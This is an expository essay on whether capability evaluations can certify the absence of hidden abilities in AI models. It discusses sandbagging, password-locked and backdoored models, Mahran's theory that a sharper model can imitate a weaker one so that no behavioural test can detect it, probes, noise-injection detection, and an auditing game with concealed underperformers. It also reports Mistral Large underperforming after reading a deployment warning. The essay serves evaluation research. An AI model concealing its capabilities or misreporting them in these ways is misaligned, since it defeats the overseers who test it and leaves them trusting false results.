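# Whether coarse-grained evaluations can certify the absence of hidden neural network capabilities

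## What it means to show that a capability is absent

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the answers. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, partly to check for unwanted abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. If the model completes such a task, the result is fairly easy to interpret. Failure is harder to interpret because the network may have a hidden capability, meaning something that it can do, or that someone can get it to do with little effort, but that the test does not show.

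How much a test can show depends on its resolution, meaning which differences in behaviour or internal workings it can distinguish. A percentage score is coarse because two networks that work quite differently inside can both score 12 percent.

### One wrong answer

Two-digit addition is a simple example, which the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) also use in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* An evaluator asks a language model "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 58.

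A single error is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some mundane causes, such as an unstable run, an ambiguous question, or software that misreads the answer. An evaluator can address these by asking many similar questions and looking for consistent failure. If the model gets all of them wrong, four explanations remain.

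- The ability is missing. Nothing in the network adds numbers, and no rewording of the question would help.
- The ability is withheld. The network can add, but performs below its true ability on the evaluation. Evaluators call this sandbagging, whether it comes from strategy on the model's part or simply from the way someone trained it.
- Nobody has elicited the ability. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's full ability, by prompting, tools, sampling or further training. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models produced "non-causal" solutions, for instance supernatural ones, in 80 to 87 percent of trials once the prompt explicitly asked for them. That was an exploratory check of 90 trials, enough to show that the models could do it and not much more.
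- The ability is dormant. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date, and none of the test questions contained it.

These categories can overlap. A password-locked model is trained to underperform unless a certain string is present, so its ability is both withheld and dormant. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that a few good demonstrations often restore the ability. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. A better prompt may be enough to reveal an unelicited ability, but refining the arithmetic questions will not uncover a trigger that nobody thought of.

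### "Cannot" depends on how hard someone tries

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This reflects an old distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance. A person who can tell a real Ming vase from a forgery may fail to do so in bad light, but they still have the skill. A language model's performance can similarly depend on the wording of the prompt, the method of sampling answers, and even how the software splits text into pieces. Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners the view that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of such conditions.

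Saying that a model cannot do X is a claim about every set of conditions, and nobody can try them all. In practice, the claim has to be relative to a budget of effort. Let E(B) be the set of elicitation procedures that require at most B effort, s(e) the model's success rate under procedure e, and τ the rate that counts as being able to do the task. Then "the model cannot do X at budget B" means that s(e) < τ for every e in E(B). A larger budget includes every procedure allowed by a smaller one, so inability at a given budget implies inability at every smaller budget, but not at larger ones.

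A neural network is a long calculation with a great many fixed numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. A prompt changes only the input to this calculation, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. In fine-tuning, a program gives an already trained model more examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, therefore treats a new prompt as a new input to the same model and a fine-tuned model as a different one. Whether a developer should care about the fine-tuned model depends on who is able to make it.

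| Effort allowed | What "the model cannot add" then claims |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | It got the sums wrong when asked in this way |
| Many wordings, many samples | No wording that the evaluator tried gives reliable sums |
| Room for long working, and retries | More calculation before the answer does not help either |
| Brief fine-tuning on a few examples | A small push to the weights does not bring the ability out |
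| Unlimited fine-tuning | A network of this design cannot learn to add |

Letting a model compute more before it answers measurably affects its score, but the size of the effect varies. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave recent models far more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, but the spread around that average was nearly as large as the gain, and the sample had only twelve problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, almost doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised results by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where they measured it. On a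 suite of computer-security puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so those scores do not establish the models' upper limits.

A flat curve of success against token budget is weak evidence of a capability limit if many of the failed runs hit the token cap. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a 2026 paper on testing AI agents, reports one model whose success on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, hardly improved as its token budget grew. That model hit its token limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed. The analysis replayed finished runs under lower limits, so it can show that a smaller budget would have done as well, but not what a larger one would have done. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives the same warning about its own near-zero result for DeepSeek v4 Pro, because the original run had a low cap and left little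 high-budget behaviour to replay.

When a prompt or training gives a model too much help, success is no longer good evidence that the model already had the ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding the numbers. Heavy fine-tuning raises the same suspicion, since it may have taught the model the skill.

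One way to tell whether training elicited a capability or taught it is to measure how much the training had to supply. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. Such small adjustments can add little, so most of the skill was presumably already present. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a comparable new one, in some cases a few bits from a single example.

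*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal state as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. An ability that one training example unlocks does not fit neatly into either account. The amount of training needed seems the better guide to risk, because an attacker who can fine-tune a model at all can certainly train it on one example. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes this approach in its guidelines, which aim to assess what a model could do with plausible improvement after training as well as what it can do now.

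### Four levels of analysis

The discussion so far has considered only the network's inputs and outputs, but researchers can also examine the computation in between. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and convert each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Layers also carry information from one position in the text to another, so the digits of 23 can influence what the model computes at the position where the answer will appear. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks a token based on those scores.

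The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input. They change with every input, so 23 + 34 and 23 + 35 produce different activations, but the weights stay the same.

The coarsest level of analysis uses only scores and transcripts. For example, an evaluator gives a model a hundred arithmetic problems, counts the correct answers and perhaps reads the working. CeSIA's *Evaluation Techniques*, a textbook chapter from a French AI-safety centre, says that the vast majority of evaluations stop at this level. Transcripts give more detail than scores, since they show when a model that scored zero on a problem had correct working and got only the last digit wrong.

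At the next level, researchers summarise activations. Their simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information. For example, to test whether a network represents that a sum involves carrying a one, as 27 + 34 does, a researcher records the residual stream h at the end of several thousand sums and marks which of them carry. A program then finds a list of coefficients w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the sums with a carry and negative for the rest. If the rule also works on sums not used to fit it, the information is present in the activations, even where the model's printed answers are wrong. A sparse autoencoder is a more ambitious tool, a second model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for.

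A successful probe shows that information is available but does not show that the network uses it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that use a model's internal states to identify which abilities a user's request calls for. The experiments did not test whether the model uses that information when it chooses a tool, and the probes' accuracy fell to between 58 and 62 percent on requests with misleading cues. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

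A circuit is finer still. It is the set of weights and intermediate quantities that together perform one computation. For addition, a researcher would trace which parts of the network bring the two final digits together and which compute the carry, then disable those parts and check that carrying fails.

At the finest level, the researcher uses all the weights, treating the network as a mathematical function and proving a claim that covers every input in a defined set, for example that the network gets at most 5 percent of all two-digit sums right. The work required grows quickly with the size of the network.

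Resolution is separate from coverage. Tracing a circuit on fifty sums can show in detail how the network computes those sums, but a different mechanism may compute others.

### Evidence of absence and a certificate of absence

A failed test can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it is not proof. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that the model has the ability. If the test would expose the ability nine times in ten when present, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to one in eleven. If the test would expose it only one time in five, the probability drops only to four in nine. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the detection rate, which the evaluator seldom knows. Sandbagging, weak elicitation and triggers all lower that rate by amounts that do not show up in the score. Repeated failures do not add up to certainty when they all have the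 same cause, such as a trigger missing from every question.

Certifying absence means establishing, under stated assumptions, that the network lacks the capability, which is a stronger claim than that a test failed to find it. A certificate has to specify the model, the effort made to elicit the capability, the success rate that counts, and the inputs it covers. Most negative results cover too few inputs. For example, an evaluator could test addition on all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in one fixed wording, always taking the model's top-scoring token. The result would be complete for that wording but would leave every other wording untested. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just twenty tokens.

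Random sampling provides partial evidence that a capability is absent. If an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random from the kind that users send and the model fails on all of them, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the model's success rate on such prompts is below about 1 percent. This bound applies to the average over ordinary prompts, so the model could still succeed every time a prompt contains a particular phrase that did not appear in the sample.

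Researchers appear to disagree about whether testing can set an upper bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper bounds, and Mahran offers a proof of a related result. However, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI-safety laboratory Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound for particular models in a particular deployment.

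The two positions are closer than they look, because Redwood's bound depends on an argument as well as a test. If a developer relies on fine-tuning, for example, the argument must show that any underperformance in the final test would also have appeared during fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning would have removed it. If it can't show both, the test score doesn't establish an upper bound on the model's capability.

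### When a release rests on a negative result

A developer who releases a model because it failed a test for a dangerous capability is assuming, often without writing it down, that the failure shows the capability is absent. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release. Testing effort that seemed generous at the time can therefore look inadequate a year later.

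For misuse by people, Redwood Research suggests comparing the labour and skill of the red team, the people a developer pays to attack its model, with those of the attackers the developer fears. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but they do not outmatch everyone who works on machine learning, which is the relevant comparison once the weights are public. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a similar match. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and fits the abilities of potential misusers.

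The same negative result can therefore justify one kind of release and not another. Suppose a model fails a set of network-intrusion tasks after thorough prompting and many retries, but without fine-tuning. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and offers no fine-tuning, the test covers a good part of what a customer could try, and the developer can repeat it as methods improve and restrict access if the result changes. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest equipment can fine-tune them, and nobody can recall the copies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers must do elicitation testing before release when they will have no control afterwards, and that they should publish the result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions.

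## What a test can prove, given what the tester can tell apart

The usual argument for treating a score as a lower bound is that testers might have gotten a higher one with more effort. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer-security tasks. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of its buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error). Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, and the model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them in several. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do, so a low score is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

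Mahran's preprint of October 2026 reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the tester instead. Software can check whether an exploit works, so the weak point in the GPT-4 Turbo case was probably the scaffold, not the grading. Other tests have a weak grader, such as a judge who reads only the final answers to worked problems and so can't tell sound reasoning from flawed, however detailed the marking scheme. From this idea, the preprint builds a small mathematical theory that describes both the tester and the model by the inputs they cannot tell apart.

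### Partitions

A two-bit example shows how the theory works. The possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The tester takes them from a file but reads only the first bit of each. The model reads both bits and can compute their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. For the model, "reads" means only that something in its computation varies with the bit.

Mahran calls the internal condition that an input s produces in an agent the percept P(s). An agent merges two inputs if they produce the same percept. The agent's partition divides the inputs into cells, each containing all the inputs that produce a given percept. The tester's partition has two cells, {00, 01} and {10, 11}, while the model's has four cells of one input each. *MAME*, a paper on human and machine vision, calls inputs that share a cell "metamers", meaning physically different inputs that a system processes as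 equivalent.

One partition refines another if each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other. The model's partition refines the tester's, so the model can tell apart everything the tester can. For many pairs of agents, neither partition refines the other. For example, a model that reads only the second bit has the cells {00, 10} and {01, 11}, which neither lie inside the tester's cells nor contain them. Mahran expects this to be normal for agents that are built differently.

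The theory assumes that an agent's reply depends on the input only through the percept. If E is the rule that turns percepts into replies, the agent's behaviour is β(s) = E(P(s)), so the agent gives the same reply to any two inputs it merges.

The same restriction applies to the tester's verdicts. Suppose the model replies "0" when asked for the XOR. That is right for 00 and wrong for 01, but the tester cannot tell which input the model received, so it will mark one of the two cases incorrectly. Mahran calls a test gradable by a tester if any two inputs the tester cannot tell apart have the same acceptable replies. This tester can therefore grade "Repeat the first bit" but not XOR.

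### Answering as if it read less

By Mahran's theorem of "emulation from above", a model that can tell apart everything the tester can is able to reproduce the behaviour of any agent that makes no distinctions beyond the tester's.

The proof constructs the imitation. Let A be the tester and B the model. Each of B's cells lies inside one of A's cells, so B's percept determines A's, and there is a function h such that P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)) for every input s. In the example, h drops the second bit. Suppose another agent replies by applying some rule E to A's percept. B can give the same reply by applying h to its own percept and then applying E, because E(h(P_B(s))) = E(P_A(s)).

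Mahran pays particular attention to an "echo test", in which the tester sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as that input. If the tester sends 01, the two-bit model can drop the second bit and reply 00. The tester reads both as 0, so it records a pass. No test that this tester can grade reveals more than the echo test about which inputs a model distinguishes, provided that each set of strings that look the same to the tester includes a possible reply.

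### A model that really merges two inputs

The companion theorem, "detection from below", covers a model that merges two inputs, meaning that nothing inside the model differs between them. The model must therefore give both the same reply. If no reply is acceptable for both, the model must fail on at least one of them, whichever reply it chooses.

For example, the model that reads only the second bit merges 00 and 10. It fails the echo test on 10 if it replies 00 to both, and on 00 if it replies 10 to both. The test has to include both inputs, since the model could pass either one alone. With real prompts, a tester can't try every pair, and how many tests it takes to hit a rare input is a separate problem.

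Some ways in which models could answer the echo test are listed below.

| Model | Replies to 00, 01, 10, 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both bits, answers as if it read only the first | 00, 00, 10, 10 | Passes all four |
| Reads only the first bit | 00, 00, 10, 10 | Passes all four |
| Reads only the second bit | 00, 01, 00, 01 | Fails on 10 and 11 |
| Reads both bits, answers as if it read only the second | 00, 01, 00, 01 | Fails on 10 and 11 |

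A pass on all four inputs proves that the model reads the first bit, but not that it reads the second. A failure proves that the model merges inputs only if we assume it would have passed if it could, which Mahran calls cooperation. Cooperation also requires the model to know what the tester can distinguish, since a model trying to pass might otherwise misjudge which replies will look right to the tester.

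This makes poor performance an unreliable sign of sandbagging. On the echo test, a detector that relied on it would flag the honest model that reads only the second bit and miss the two-bit model that poses as a one-bit model. Mahran therefore recommends that any trial of a sandbagging detector include honestly weak models, matched to the performance the concealing models display, because without them a detector that only picks up weakness can appear to detect concealment.

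A model's self-report adds nothing to the test. A tester that reads both bits can use an XOR test to refute a one-bit model's report that it reads both. But a two-bit model can report that it reads only one bit and then behave as a one-bit model would, which makes the false report look true.

### Exact imitation defeats a sharper tester too

Suppose the tester can now read both bits, so it can grade XOR. The correct replies to the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The two-bit model still answers as if it could read only the first bit, so it replies 0, 0, 1, 1 and gets two right. A model that can read only the first bit, and repeats it, gives the same replies. The tester can tell that two answers are wrong, but not whether the model is unable to compute XOR or is hiding that it can.

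Mahran proves this in general. A model at least as sharp as some weaker agent can match that agent's behaviour exactly, and then no behavioural test can distinguish them, at any resolution or with any number of questions. A tester can catch a flaw in the imitation only on an input where the two agents' replies look different to the tester. Replies of 0 to 00 and 1 to 01 would prove that the model reads the second bit, but not that it had been concealing anything, because some agent that conceals nothing would behave the same way.

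A second tester who reads only the second bit would be useful here. Neither tester can grade XOR alone, but by pooling what they read they can distinguish all four inputs. Ten more testers who read only the first bit would add no distinctions. Mahran shows that an extra observer helps in this sense exactly when it can tell apart some pair that none of the others can. A source the model can't influence, such as a system log, is especially valuable because the model's account would have to match it.

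The imitation theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that imitated a weaker one on every possible input would never use its extra ability unless somebody changed its weights. The practical danger is a model that imitates a weaker one on the inputs testers try but behaves differently on others. The theorem assumes a fixed network, so its limit does not apply to testers who can fine-tune the model.

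This workaround has limits, which Barnett and Thiergart describe. Evaluators can fine-tune a model to reveal its skill at finding known kinds of security flaw because they have examples to train on, but they have no examples of attacks nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, which might use abilities no human evaluator has found, than about misuse by people. For misuse, they accept that testing could in principle suffice if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they doubt that current evaluations are good enough.

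Their argument is broader than Mahran's because it covers any ability that further work might bring out, but it does not establish how much effort would be enough in a given case. Mahran's argument covers only the ability to distinguish inputs, but for that ability it holds even with unlimited questioning. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model cooperated. A developer who fine-tunes the model relies instead on Redwood Research's condition that training would have removed any underperformance. Researchers can at least check that condition on models trained to conceal their abilities.

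### What a failed probe proves

A probe reads activations, so the model can't evade it just by changing its reply. But a probe also has its own partition, because it can give different activations the same reading. If two inputs get different readings, their activations must differ, but if they get the same reading, their activations may or may not be identical.

XOR provides a small example. Suppose the two-bit model stores its input as the activations (a, b), one number per bit, so that nothing is missing. A researcher trains a linear probe to read off the XOR. The probe computes f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "1" when the result is positive. To be right on every input it needs f(0,1) and f(1,0) to be positive, and f(0,0) and f(1,1) to be zero or negative. But

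f(0,1) + f(1,0) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c = f(0,0) + f(1,1),

so the same sum would have to be both positive and not positive. No choice of coefficients works. The probe can get at most three of the four inputs right, even though both bits are sitting in the activations in plain form.

Mahran concludes that a null result from a probe proves absence only if the probe gives different readings for any two different representations the model can produce. A yes-or-no probe cannot do this for four distinct representations, because it has only two possible readings. Even a probe that meets this condition proves absence only at the place where the researcher attached it, since the model might carry the same information at another layer or another position in the text.

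### When two inputs leave the same internal state

The strictest test compares the activations directly, without a probe. If the complete state at some layer is identical for two inputs, and no other path carries the difference, then later layers have no ability to distinguish those inputs, because they apply the same fixed calculation to the same numbers.

Suppose the first layer of a network receives two bits and passes on only the first. The later layers then can't distinguish 00 from 01, so the network cannot compute the XOR of the two bits, whatever the later weights are. Retraining the later layers would not change this, but retraining the first layer might. A certificate of this kind therefore covers only some forms of fine-tuning, and the evaluator has to specify which.

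The condition about other paths is easy to violate. In a transformer, later layers can use activations from earlier positions in the text, so "complete state" means the activations at all positions. At the final layer, the last position alone determines the next token, but the token after that may again depend on earlier positions. A tool or a search index could also reintroduce the difference. The argument is simplest where the design provides no path. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives an example it calls trivial: the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, show that it cannot process audio. The paper also warns that such arguments get harder for highly autonomous systems, which could acquire what they lack.

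Exact merging seems to be very rare in language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under ordinary conditions a transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different final state at the last position. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. For a network built from smooth components, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, much as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of merging the pair. Training by gradient descent keeps that probability at zero because its steps do not map a region with volume into a set without any.

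They also searched directly for different prompts that produce the same internal state. Among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code (about five billion pairs), no two gave the same last-position state at any layer they checked. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This produced over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no match. Exceptions exist, but they have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens in the vocabulary exactly the same starting numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to a model's next-token probabilities.

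The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no merged prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The guarantee that training preserves separation also doesn't cover low-precision training steps or the clipping of large updates.

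Rounding matters most for very repetitive text. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy in which the last token appears one extra time. They proved that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if information about position fades with distance. At finite precision the states eventually become identical, so the model can't respond to the two sequences differently. In Gemma 7B, the gap between the final states for strings of ones approached the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a more general continuity result for this type of transformer and describes the repeated last token as a special case.

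This comes close to a practical certificate of inability, but only for those inputs in that format. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully improved its performance considerably, so the wrong answers alone don't show that the zero had vanished from the model's state. Some of them look more like results of weak elicitation.

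The rarity of merging makes absence harder to certify. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure on the last-position state is not due to missing information. In Mahran's terms, nearly every language model already has the finest possible partition of its prompts, so detection from below will seldom find a merged pair. Mahran accepts this for any system that can copy its input, and attributes such a system's wrong answers to a lack of competence.

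### Distinguishing inputs and doing the task

A model has to distinguish 00 from 01 to compute XOR, but distinguishing them is not sufficient. A network that stores both bits and produces its answer with a single weighted sum and a threshold has the same form as the linear probe, so the same algebra shows that it can't compute XOR with any weights. The network is unable to compute XOR even though it merges no inputs, and no amount of fine-tuning can change that unless someone adds another layer. This inability depends on what the network can calculate from its percepts, which Mahran's theory leaves out.

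Information can be present in a large model and still be hard to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that, by the uniqueness theorem, the hidden states determine a single correct text, but computing it efficiently is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues used the states at every position to recover 100 twenty-token prompts exactly from the small model GPT-2, taking about 28 seconds each on average. They left an efficient method for the last state alone to future work. If researchers with full access lack such a method, one can't assume that the model's later layers can extract every detail either.

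The same gap weakens the imitation theorem. Mahran proves that a rule for imitating the weaker agent exists, but not that a network can compute it or that training will find it. Dropping one bit is trivial, but to imitate a weaker language model exactly, a network would have to reproduce that model's response to every prompt, including its particular mistakes. Models trained to do this only approximate their targets, so a tester who can make fine enough distinctions could detect the difference.

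The theory also assumes that the model has no memory between questions, so the same input always produces the same reply. Suppose the upgraded tester always asks for the XOR of 00 and then of 01. A model that reads only the first bit but counts the questions could pass by answering 0 and then 1, without distinguishing the inputs. For a plain language model, the tester can largely solve this problem by treating the whole conversation as the input. The theorems don't cover an AI agent that keeps notes between sessions unless the tester resets it.

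Random replies weaken the test less. Suppose a model treats 00 and 10 as the same input and answers the echo test at random, giving a first bit of 1 with probability p. It passes on 10 with probability p and on 00 with probability 1 − p, so it passes on both with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. If the tester repeats each input m times, the chance that the model passes every time is at most 4⁻ᵐ, which is below one in a thousand for five repetitions.

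Covering all the inputs is harder. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on stopping software from gaining permissions it should not have, shows that finitely many interactions can't establish an unbounded property, because a safe system and an unsafe one may agree on all of them. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) shows that a tampered system can match the original on every input the evaluation can draw and still produce harmful outputs on other inputs. When the set of cases is finite and explicit, *Conflux* allows a stronger result, which it reports as "exhausted with no violation" rather than "no violation found within the bound". In the two-bit world, four questions are enough to establish what the model does on every input, but the two-bit model posing as a one-bit model would still pass for one.

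Access to the weights does not remove the problem in general either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some simple classes of network, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient inspection of the weights can distinguish a tampered network from a clean one.

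## Models trained to underperform

When an ordinary model fails a test, the evaluator has no independent record of what the model can do, so nobody knows how often such tests miss an ability. With a password-locked model, a researcher can measure the true score using the password, then give the model to an evaluator who doesn't have it. If the evaluator fails to find an ability that the password revealed, the researcher knows that the evaluator's method missed it.

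*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports a blinded experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic. A team of investigators received five models, two of which had been trained to underperform. The team classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it was allowed to train them. Earlier experiments had suggested that detecting underperformance was easier.

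### A few examples undo the lock

Greenblatt and Roger deliberately trained models to hide capabilities so they could test ways of recovering them. For coding, they used a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model that answered like the much smaller Pythia-1B unless given a password. Their main experiments covered 3,837 coding problems, 12,500 maths problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They set aside 30 percent of each dataset for attempts to unlock the model and measured success on a separate 20 percent, so memorising the training answers would not have helped.

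When the answers were long, fine-tuning on one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and Roger suggest that this is because a single letter carries less information than a complete answer and is easier to memorise.

Better demonstrations helped more than extra ones. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but did not reach their own full performance. On code criticism, even training on correct reference answers left a large gap. Training on examples from the strong model that the locked model imitated when given the password nearly closed the gap, but an evaluator would not normally have those examples.

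Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, recovered most of the ability even without good demonstrations, as long as the evaluator could recognise a good answer and the weak demonstrations used to start training were not too weak. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve others, including some locked behind a different password.

Hofstätter and colleagues later compared elicitation methods on models with locks that were harder to undo. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning still recovered the ability in these models, but steering the network's activations failed on the hardened ones. An evaluator who tried only steering would have wrongly reported that the hardened models lacked the ability.

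### Noise that raises a score

Fine-tuning needs training examples for each task, which can take a lot of work to write. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that needs no training examples. They added random numbers to a model's weights and tested it again. If the model is already doing as well as it can, this noise should lower its score. If the model is underperforming, the noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the ability, and then the score rises.

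They increased the noise in 100 small steps, tested the model at each step, and repeated the sweep with five sets of random numbers. Then they calculated an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. The average ratios for models doing their best ran from 1.00 to 1.14, and those for underperforming models from 1.18 to 10.3. A simple classifier that saw only φ was right 96.2 percent of the time on models left out of its training.

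Most of the underperforming models were told to answer wrongly. Two were password-locked, with ratios of 5.0 on grade-school maths problems and 3.1 on questions about hazardous knowledge. Mistral Large was told to do its best but came across a note in which a developer warned that nobody would deploy the model if it did too well at maths. Its ratio was 1.5, compared with 1.08 when the developer warned about doing badly instead. This was a single measurement, but it is the closest of these cases to underperformance that nobody asked for.

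A high ratio doesn't always mean the ability has come back. The ratio of 10.3 came from school science questions, mostly with four options. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, the model must have scored about 10 percent or less without noise. Guessing would have scored about 25 percent, so noise that only scrambled the answers could have produced a ratio of 2.5. The low starting score itself shows that something in the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because the model couldn't otherwise stay so far below chance.

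### Five models and two teams

The auditing game was a harder test because the investigators also had to recognize models that were not underperforming. A red team of three or four people prepared the five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to judge which models were underperforming and on which tests, without knowing how the models had been trained.

The five tests were:

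- BIG-Bench Hard, a set of common-sense and multi-step reasoning problems
- BigCodeBench, which asks for the code of a function from its description
- Intercode CTF, with 78 security puzzles in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden string
- GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts
- tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent

Cedar, one of the two underperforming models, did worse than it could on most of these tests. It scored 75 percent on BIG-Bench Hard without its password and 90 percent with it, 31 and 58 percent on Intercode CTF, and 59 and 96 percent at tic-tac-toe. The gaps on the other two tests were 4 and 8 points. Oak underperformed only on Intercode CTF, where it scored 28 percent without the password and 41 percent with it. The rules required a gap of at least 10 points on one test, so that the red team could show the ability was there.

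The other three models were honest, meaning nobody had trained them to underperform, but each was unusual in some way. Baobab, like Oak, overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple occasionally switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 300 extra layers that passed their input through unchanged, so it had 73 billion parameters but computed exactly the same function as the original.

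The blue team had the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a known honest reference. It was not allowed to compare the five models with one another, because a real auditor would often have only one to examine. It spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase, in which it could prompt the models and read their activations but not train them. In the second phase, which added another 80 person-hours, it could also train them. To win, the team had to give each underperforming model at least a 90 percent probability of underperforming and each honest model at most 50 percent.

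| Model | What it did | Credence in underperformance, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on Intercode CTF only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded with empty layers | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It was most confident that Oak was underperforming on BIG-Bench Hard, at 92 percent, but Oak had no lock on that test. It put the probability for Intercode CTF at 75 percent. Its report described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, the team corrected its verdicts on Cedar and Maple but got Oak wrong.

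The game is useful for showing how each method went wrong, but its numbers don't give a detection rate. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none about 19 percent of the time. Taylor and colleagues also think the blue team probably exaggerated its credences, since the scoring rules rewarded figures above 90 percent.

### Transcripts and prompts

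Reading transcripts had worked in an easier practice game, where the team had 40 person-hours and the honest models had no odd habits. One underperforming model, Tarun, made coding mistakes that looked deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table or rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The team put 91 percent credence on Tarun being an underperformer and cleared all three honest models. It put only 49 percent on the other underperforming model, whose mistakes resembled a weaker model's.

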